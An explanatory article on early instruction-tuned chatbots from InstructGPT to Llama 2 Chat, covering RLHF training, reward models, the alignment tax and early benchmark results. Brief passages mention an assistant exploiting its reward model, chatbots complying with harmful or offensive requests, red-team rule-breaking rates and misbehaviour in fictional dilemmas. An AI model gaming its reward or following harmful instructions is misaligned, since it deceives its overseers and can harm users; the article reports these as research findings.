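# What early instruction-tuned chatbots could do, and how reliable they were

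## What were the early instruction-tuned chatbots?

The early instruction-tuned chatbots were conversational programs that technology companies opened to outside users between early 2022 and the end of 2023. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 Chat followed within eight months of its launch. All were built on large language models, which predict how a piece of text continues. Developers trained these models further to act as assistants. The chatbots wrote fluent essays, poems and computer code and responded to questions on almost any subject, but they also made mistakes, which they wrote just as fluently.

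### How a base model handles a request

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two Google executives, Hsiao and Collins (2023), compared such a model to a "prediction engine" in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. They added that always picking the most probable word would make responses uncreative, so Google kept some randomness in the choice. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. A prompt is the text the user gives the model to continue.

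The first of these systems used GPT-3 as its base model, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). GPT-3 could fail to follow a plain request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, and compared the two models' responses to a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. In the published example, GPT-3 responded with a list of more requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. InstructGPT explained that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. On a web page, a line like that prompt may well appear in a list of similar lines, so GPT-3's output was a plausible continuation rather than a malfunction. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI,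 gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

Users of base models therefore learned to write prompts whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. The standard method was the few-shot prompt, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explored at length in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. To get a translation, the user writes several English sentences, each with its French version, and ends with an untranslated one. The most likely continuation is then the missing French. Brown and colleagues typically gave 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens allowed. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The type of prompt affects the score even though the model stays the same. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with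 one-shot and 71.2% with few-shot.

Instruction tuning removes much of the need for such careful prompting. Developers train a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, until a plain request is enough. They can then train it on human feedback, where people compare the model's responses and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Neither method adds much knowledge. OpenAI said InstructGPT's extra training took under 2% of the computation and data used to train GPT-3, and that it unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. In 2023 it reported the same pattern for GPT-4: human feedback did not improve the model's exam results, but without it the model needed careful prompting to respond to a question by answering it.

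### From research models to a product

Research groups ran the first large tests of instruction tuning, and they were not trying to build chatbots. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, September 2021) presented Google's FLAN, a base model of 137 billion parameters further trained on 62 existing research datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten wordings for each. To check that the model had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and tested each group on a model that had not trained on it. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although for that count the researchers used whichever wording had done best in a preliminary trial. The same training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

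A month later BigScience, an open research collaboration, released T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, for anyone to download. Its paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), used a stricter test by reporting the median score across all available wordings of a task rather than the best score. T0 still matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Training on more wordings per dataset also narrowed the spread of scores across wordings, an early sign that developers could make models less sensitive to phrasing.

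*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) describes Google's LaMDA, a model built for conversation from the start. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. Crowdworkers chatted with it and labelled its responses as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe, and the team used the labels to train it further. Because models of that generation tended to produce "plausible but incorrect statements", the team also trained LaMDA to look up claims with outside tools such as a search system. Larger models conversed better, but size alone improved safety and agreement with sources much less.

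InstructGPT was the first of these models to become a company's standard product. On 27 January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing, OpenAI made it the default on its API, the interface that lets other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that labellers hired by OpenAI preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the full GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

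The same researchers also trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets and compared these two versions and InstructGPT with a common reference model. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the reference 73% of the time, against 30% for the FLAN version and 27% for the T0 version. The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, since the prompts came from customers who had been using an earlier version of it. The prompts also show what people wanted from such a model. In nearly 46% of them, customers asked for generated text, such as a short story, and in another 11% they asked for ideas. Classification, which was common in the research datasets, made up 3.5%.

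### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and called it a sibling of InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). The company started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and used nearly the same method as for InstructGPT, with conversations added to the training data. The launch post compares the two models' answers to a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described the visit as real and Columbus as excited, while ChatGPT's answer noted that he died in 1506 and then described an imagined visit.

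The post also listed the system's faults:

- It sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or made no sense.
- Small changes in wording could change the result. One phrasing of a question might bring a claim not to know, and a slight rephrasing the correct answer.
- It was often wordy and overused certain phrases, among them the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI.
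- Given an ambiguous request, it usually guessed at the meaning instead of asking.
- It sometimes complied with harmful requests, or showed bias, despite training to refuse.

The list describes the model as it was at the time, and OpenAI has since added a note above the post saying that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially since then".

According to a press account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed one million in five days. Early users shared stories, raps, jokes and working code that it had written. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a news item from the following week, also reported failures at multiplying algebraic expressions and at a puzzle about a family of three. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily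 banned ChatGPT's answers because its moderators could not keep up with the misleading ones. About two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for writing scientific papers, after users got it to produce serious-sounding dissertations on land squid and on the health benefits of eating ground glass.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked ChatGPT some basic questions about information security and found most of the answers plausible but wrong. In a tweet that VentureBeat (2023) reprinted, he said ChatGPT was often very good for learning, but warned that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 10 December, "It's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now."

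### The rivals of 2023

Google announced Bard in early February 2023, one day before Microsoft announced its new Bing. A promotional video for Bard contained a factual error, which cut the market value of Google's parent company by $100 billion, according to Thurrott's *Google’s Bard AI Launches in Early Access Today*. When Bard opened in March, Google's Hsiao and Collins chose to show an example of its mistakes, in which it gave the wrong scientific name for a houseplant.

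Microsoft (2023) connected its Bing chatbot to a search engine, so that answers drew on current web pages and linked to them. Microsoft initially said only that the chatbot ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that this was the model, according to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023). Bing's users had by then been talking to an early version for five weeks. Two days after the announcement, Morris (2023) found the waiting list almost gone, as described in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*.

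Anthropic, an AI company that presented its assistant Claude as "helpful, honest, and harmless", tested it privately with a few partners before offering it more widely in two sizes (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). Meta instead released its Llama 2 models for free, for both research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented base models and chat models together, which let outside researchers compare a model before and after its training as an assistant. That training combined example responses with human feedback (*A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models*, 2025).

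| System | Maker | Underlying model | Opened | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 27 January 2022, as API default | Customers of the API | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | A GPT-3.5 model | 30 November 2022 | Anyone who signed up, free | OpenAI |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Early GPT-4, adapted for search | 7 February 2023 | People on a waiting list; nearly everyone by mid-March | Microsoft, Morris |
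| GPT-4 | OpenAI | GPT-4 base model | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers ($20 a month); developers on a waiting list | OpenAI, Morris |
| Claude and Claude Instant | Anthropic | Anthropic's own; no base model named | 14 March 2023 | Businesses and others on request; users of Quora's Poe app | Anthropic |
| Bard | Google | A lightweight LaMDA | 21 March 2023 | People in the US and UK who signed up | Hsiao and Collins |
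| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 18 July 2023 | Anyone, free, under Meta's licence | Meta |

### One name, several models

OpenAI kept changing the model behind ChatGPT while the product's name stayed the same. The release notes collected in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* list three updates in the first nine weeks. The update of 15 December 2022 made the model less likely to refuse to answer questions. OpenAI announced better factual accuracy on 9 January 2023, then further gains in accuracy and better mathematics on 30 January. Counts of unanswered questions from the first week of December and from Christmas would therefore describe different versions of the model. Testers could note the version, which appeared below the text box, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality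 and math skills* (2022).

From March 2023 the name ChatGPT covered two models, since subscribers could choose GPT-4 while everyone else stayed on GPT-3.5. In the API, OpenAI planned to update the model called "gpt-4" automatically. Developers who wanted a fixed model had to ask for "gpt-4-0314", the version of 14 March, which the company promised to support for only three months. Complaints about Bing Chat from February 2023 are evidence about an early GPT-4 combined with Microsoft's search system, even though GPT-4 had not yet been released under its own name. A result from this period therefore means little without a version and a date. The models in ChatGPT still change while its name stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-5 and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February.

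### Capability, accuracy and reliability

People who praised the early chatbots and people who complained about them were often describing different properties. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time. Average accuracy is the share of a set of questions it answers correctly. Reliability is how well a user can predict when it will be right.

Suppose two chatbots each take the same 100 questions, 20 of them long multiplications and 80 on other subjects, and each gets 80 right. The first gets only the multiplications wrong. The second gets ten multiplications wrong, along with ten questions scattered across history, medicine and law, which it answers as confidently as the ones it gets right. The second is more capable at arithmetic, but the first is far easier to rely on because its user can learn to use a calculator for long multiplication and trust the other answers, while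 the second chatbot's user has to check everything.

ChatGPT was capable of answering the question correctly but not reliable, since it did so only after the question was reworded. Narayanan's complaint was also about reliability. A model can score higher on average and still be unreliable. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model on the company's own tests of factual accuracy. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 was still "not fully reliable" and advised human review, or no use at all, where the stakes were high.

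## How did instruction tuning and human feedback shape their behaviour?

A base model continues text whether or not the continuation helps anyone, so a developer who wants an assistant has to show it which continuations people want. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in three steps, and used nearly the same steps for ChatGPT. People first wrote good responses for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked responses written by models, and OpenAI trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the assistant to write responses that the reward model scored higher. Using such a reward model to train an assistant is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

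Ouyang and colleagues used a different set of prompts for each step:

| Step | What people supplied | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A model response | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | An order, best to worst, for 4 to 9 responses | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

### Demonstrations

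OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To choose them, it tested whether applicants agreed with its staff about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and how well they handled delicate requests.

The team also needed instructions to respond to, but GPT-3's customers rarely sent any. The labellers therefore wrote the first prompts themselves, inventing some and basing others on the uses customers had listed when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on the labellers' responses and let customers test it in early 2021. Those customers did send instructions, and their prompts supplied most of the data for the later steps. The researchers removed personal details from the training prompts, used no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the models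 only on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on.

In this step GPT-3 still learned to predict the next token, but now in responses that labellers had written. The researchers trained it on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which usually means that a model is memorising its training data. But people liked its responses better with more passes. Evidently, predicting what a particular labeller would write is a different skill from writing responses that labellers like, which is what the remaining steps trained the model to do.

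### The reward model

For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The researchers discarded ties.

The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a new final layer. Given a prompt and a response, it produces a single number, the reward, instead of probabilities for the next token. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

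$$L(\theta) = -E\left[\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)\big)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, which training adjusts.
- $x$ is the prompt. In each pair, $a$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $b$ the one that lost.
- The sum runs over all the pairs in one labeller's ranking, and $E$ means an average over all the rankings.
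- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- The fraction divides the sum by the number of pairs. This stops a prompt with 36 comparisons from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6.

Suppose the reward model gives two responses rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first response is about 73%. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller preferred the other, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training changes the rewards more.

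Only the difference between two rewards matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. The researchers fixed the scale by setting the average reward of the labellers' own demonstrations to zero. A response with a positive reward therefore scores higher than the average demonstration.

When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example solved this and saved computation. The team also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable, so they used the 6-billion-parameter model to score assistants of every size, including one almost thirty times larger.

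### Reinforcement learning

In each round of the last step, the software picks a customer's prompt, the assistant writes a response and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the assistant's parameters slightly, to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

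$$J(\phi) = E_{x,y}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,E_{x,y}\left[\log\frac{p_\phi(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_t\big[\log p_\phi(t)\big]$$

- $\phi$ stands for the assistant's parameters.
- $p_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant, as it now stands, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the model trained on demonstrations.
- $E_{x,y}$ means an average over the prompts and the responses that the assistant writes to them.
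- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward, as before.
- $\beta$, set to 0.02, controls the cost of moving away from the demonstration-trained model.
- $t$ is a piece of the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-3, and $E_t$ means an average over such pieces.
- $\gamma$, set to 27.8, controls how much the original text counts.

The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement, and an assistant trained hard enough against it will find responses that score well but that people dislike. Suppose the assistant comes to favour a response of 100 tokens and makes each token twice as probable as it was after the demonstrations. The logarithm of the ratio is then 100 × log 2, or about 69.3. With $\beta$ at 0.02,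 the penalty is 0.02 × 69.3, or about 1.39, so the change is worthwhile only if the response earns at least that much extra reward. Labellers gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with $\beta$ at 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The $\gamma$ term keeps the assistant good at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI added it to repair damage to other abilities, and it has little effect on how much labellers like the responses.

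No term in either formula measures whether a response is true. Truth affects the reward only to the extent that labellers noticed errors and ranked the responses containing them lower.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. With a few-shot prompt for GPT-3, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best wording, and the team used the prompt that scored highest with the reward model. Training on demonstrations alone worked better than prompting, and adding RLHF improved the results further. Even the smallest InstructGPT beat the full GPT-3, so for these customers' requests the extra training helped more than making the model a hundred times larger.

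These figures could have reflected the tastes of the people who supplied the training data. To check, the researchers hired other labellers who had supplied none of it, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on them. InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and it made up fewer details when working from a supplied text.

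InstructGPT also beat the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on the FLAN and T0 datasets, winning 78% of direct comparisons with the FLAN version and 79% with the T0 version. The three models had learned from different kinds of instructions. Researchers tend to build datasets around tasks that software can mark, such as classifying a review or answering a question with a known answer. Customers mostly wanted new text or ideas, which together made up about 57% of their prompts. Classification and question answering made up only about 18%, including 12.4% for open question answering, where the prompt does not supply the answer.

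Ouyang and colleagues also thought the inputs in the research datasets had too little variety. They trained on about a million examples from each collection, but the reward model's scores for the FLAN version stopped rising after about 400,000, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped. The comparison gives little evidence about which training is better for classification, a task that few customers requested.

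### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's training lowered its performance on some public benchmarks. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people intend. If the loss is large, developers have a reason to use the less well-behaved model. The scores below are on scales from 0 to 100 and come from models with 175 billion parameters, given prompts without examples.

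| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF without original text | RLHF with original text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Find an answer in a passage, or recognise that it is missing | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Count, compare or calculate from a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
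| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Adding GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. On DROP it recovered only about two of the fourteen points lost. Most of that loss had already appeared in the model trained on demonstrations alone, before any reinforcement learning.

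Some of that loss may come from the form of the answers. DROP is scored by how closely the wording matches a short target answer, and few-shot prompts show a model what form to use. With such prompts, the demonstration-trained model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, and InstructGPT scored 33.3. InstructGPT caught up with GPT-3 on SQuADv2. The models had therefore largely kept their ability to work out the answers, but users who asked a question without giving examples benefited less from it.

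The researchers also tested a larger KL penalty, which keeps the assistant closer to an earlier model. When they raised $\beta$ to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the benchmark scores did not fully recover and the reward fell sharply. Doubling the length of training pushed the small model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 slightly below GPT-3's, even with the original text mixed in. More RLHF could therefore undo the benefit of mixing in that text.

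### Whose preferences the models learned

The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI's researchers also influenced their judgements by writing their instructions and answering questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers determined the topics through the prompts they sent. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in those employees' networks. More than 96% of the data was in English.

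Two labellers agreed on which of two responses was better about 73% of the time, or 77% among labellers hired only for testing. The reward model predicted the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers whose comparisons were in its training data, and 69.6% of the time for other labellers. It therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. Where labellers would have disagreed, the reward model learned the preference of whoever got the task, and the researchers could not tell which comparisons were contested.

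While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have meant deciding which requests a model should refuse. That decision can depend on the use, since a developer building a filter for abusive messages may have good reason to ask for examples of abuse.

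A test of toxic language showed the effect of that choice. The researchers had the models complete sentences and used software to score the results, with higher scores meaning more toxic text. Without any instruction, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored 0.23. With instructions to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.20 while GPT-3's stayed at 0.23. With instructions to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT's score rose to 0.40 and GPT-3's only to 0.29. Training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

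### What ChatGPT changed

For ChatGPT, OpenAI kept the three steps but changed the data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with InstructGPT's data, which it had converted into dialogue form. To collect rankings, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives for the trainers to rank. Trainers could now favour a message because it fit the conversation so far. OpenAI repeated the process several times, so later rankings could cover the mistakes of a newer model.

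OpenAI illustrated the result with the question about Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT was known to handle questions with false premises poorly. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises, and proposed having people write prompts designed to make the model fail. ChatGPT corrected the premise about Columbus but still answered by imagining the visit.

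OpenAI credited the dialogue format with making such corrections possible, but one example chosen by the company is weak evidence. ChatGPT also started from a newer base model than InstructGPT, so the difference between them could come from the new data, the new model, or both.

### Other recipes of the time

Google's LaMDA used human ratings mainly to choose among replies when answering. Thoppilan and colleagues trained one model both to write replies and to predict how crowdworkers would rate them. The model wrote several candidate replies, discarded those whose predicted safety was too low, and showed the user the one with the highest weighted score, which counted being sensible three times as much as being either specific or interesting. The team also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in existing dialogue, and trained the model to write similar ones.

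The three quality ratings guard against models scoring well with generic replies. In an earlier Google test, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models. Such a program does badly once raters also judge whether replies are specific to the conversation. A reward model that learns only from overall rankings has no separate score for specificity.

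LaMDA was trained to check the factual claims in its own drafts. Crowdworkers looked up its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote its replies, and their queries and corrections became training data. In one published conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft said that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which was implausible because his career was largely over before her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source. In tests, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world.

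*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) presented Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. DeepMind combined human preferences with explicit rules. The researchers broke good conversation down into plain-language rules, such as not pretending to have a human identity, and asked raters about each one separately. This showed what was wrong with a response, which a low rank alone would not. Sparrow also showed raters evidence from sources alongside its factual claims so that they could check them. The evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The 78% is not directly comparable with LaMDA's 73.2%, since the two teams used different questions and definitions. Both figures measure whether a source supports the answer,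 and the source may be wrong.

Anthropic's early work treated helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more useful of two replies. In another, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. Anthropic then trained the assistant on both kinds of judgement, whereas OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first. The two aims conflicted because evasive replies, which are rarely harmful, are rarely useful either.

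Anthropic's later method, Constitutional AI, uses a model to do much of the judging of harm. A model drafts a response to a harmful request, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it, and the developers train on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness in the reinforcement learning. People still judge helpfulness. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), noted that writing the principles down also makes a system's values more transparent. Written principles are easier to inspect and change than the thousands of individual rankings that set much of the standard for InstructGPT, although the model that applies them can still misjudge a case.

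Developers in 2026 still use demonstrations and reinforcement learning, but they put more weight on explaining the principles behind good behaviour. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance around five values. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company's models "do not yet fully reflect" them. In experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on examples of good conduct cut its misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%.

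## How well did they answer questions?

OpenAI published no benchmark scores for ChatGPT when it launched, so outside researchers ran the first broad tests. They mostly used public datasets and gave ChatGPT zero-shot prompts.

Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, 2023) tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. It had no API yet, so they used the website and kept their samples small. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (*ChatGPT*, 2023) also had no API, so they used an unofficial program and up to 20 accounts. Laskar, Bari and colleagues (*A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, 2023) entered prompts on the website by hand until the API opened, then used that. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (*Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing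 Task Solver?*, 2023) compared ChatGPT with text-davinci-003, an earlier GPT-3.5 model that also followed instructions.

| Study | Version of ChatGPT | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | 15 December 2022 | 23 datasets, 30 to 200 examples for most tasks |
| Kocoń and colleagues | Website, early 2023 | 25 tasks, over 38,000 prompts |
| Laskar and colleagues | 15 December 2022, then the API model gpt-3.5-turbo | 140 tasks, 255,000 responses |
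| Qin and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | 20 datasets |

### A generalist against specialists

Before chatbots, a developer who wanted software to detect spam or answer questions about a document usually trained a model on thousands of labelled examples of that one task. Kocoń and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the best such specialised model they could find or train for each task. They expressed the gap as a loss:

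$$\text{loss} = 100\% \times \frac{S-C}{S}$$

On a test of answering questions from a passage, ChatGPT scored 69.2, about 24% lower than the specialised model's 90.8.

The specialised model outscored ChatGPT on all 25 tasks. ChatGPT averaged 56.5 against 73.7, and its average loss was 25.5%. The gap varied widely between tasks, as these six examples show. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | ChatGPT | Specialised model | Loss |
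|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise sarcasm in tweets | 49.9 | 53.6 | 7% |
| Answer reading questions from Chinese schools' English exams | 76.4 | 84.7 | 10% |
| Solve grade-school maths problems | 71.4 | 83.2 | 14% |
| Recognise spam text messages | 82.7 | 99.4 | 17% |
| Answer from a passage, or recognise that it has no answer | 69.2 | 90.8 | 24% |
| Name the emotions in Reddit comments | 25.6 | 52.8 | 52% |

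ChatGPT did worst on emotion, with an average loss of 53% on the eight emotion tasks and 13% on the other 17. But five of those eight tasks used the same collection of Reddit comments, so a single dataset accounts for much of the gap. The correct answers in that collection are also matters of opinion. In four of the five tasks, ChatGPT had to predict which of 28 labels a particular person had chosen, after seeing at most three of that person's earlier choices.

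Qin and colleagues found the same pattern on most of their datasets. ChatGPT scored 53 at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in news text, while the best specialised model scored 95.

Specialised models scored higher partly because their answers matched the expected form. Kocoń and colleagues had to clean up about a quarter of ChatGPT's answers on the passage test by hand before they could score them. On summaries of news articles, Laskar and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored far below specialised models on word overlap with a reference summary. Yet when they compared 100 pairs of summaries themselves, they preferred ChatGPT's 78% of the time on one dataset and 92% on the other. A company that needed to sort millions of messages still had good reason to train a specialised model in 2023, but this wasn't an option for someone with a single question and no training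 data.

### Facts and common sense

ChatGPT was good at short factual questions. Laskar and colleagues found that it answered 85.9% of questions correctly on the trivia collection TriviaQA with zero-shot prompts, compared with 64.3% for GPT-3 in 2020. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Laskar's team had people check answers that its scoring software could not match. ChatGPT scored only about 50% on two collections of questions that people had typed into a search engine, but still did well above the other models in the comparison.

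Some of ChatGPT's apparent errors were errors in the answer key. On another set of factual questions, it scored 68%, which rose to 71.1% when the researchers replaced outdated answers in the key. It also missed questions about recent events because its training data ended in 2021.

ChatGPT's knowledge was uneven across school and university subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67%, scoring 79% in the social sciences but only 57% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

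ChatGPT also did well on common sense. Bang and colleagues asked it whether short statements such as "knife chop rock" were plausible. It called that one implausible and explained that knives are made for softer materials such as food, paper or wood. It judged 28 of 30 statements correctly. It also correctly assessed 46 of 50 scientific claims about COVID-19, from a collection that includes the myth that drinking bleach prevents infection.

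### Where reasoning failed

The best-known figure from the early tests is ChatGPT's 63.41% accuracy at reasoning. Bang and colleagues pooled 634 answers across ten kinds of reasoning, and the result depends heavily on which questions they chose. Nearly 30% of the answers were about the positions of objects, one of ChatGPT's weakest subjects. They also counted 60 questions twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an improved one. Weighting the ten kinds equally and using only the improved prompts gives an average of about 71%.

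The scores for separate kinds of question are more useful. In October 2023 the researchers repeated most of the tests on GPT-4.

| What the question required | ChatGPT, December 2022 | GPT-4, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense | 80 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Timing of events | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Cause and effect | 24 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Position of two objects | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
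| Position after a chain of nine relations | 7 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Family relationships in a story | 13 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Mathematics | 13 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Combining facts from two documents | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

A score of 13 out of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The mathematics result is even less certain because it is 7 out of 30 in the paper's text but 13 in its tables.

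Chatbots made mistakes on questions that took several steps to answer. In one story, Jason took his grandson Donald fishing, and Russell enjoyed fishing with his brother Donald. When asked how Russell was related to Jason, ChatGPT said he was Jason's brother. It repeated the last relationship in the text instead of combining the two to get the correct answer, grandson. GPT-4 answered nearly all the family questions correctly but failed most questions that required combining information from two documents.

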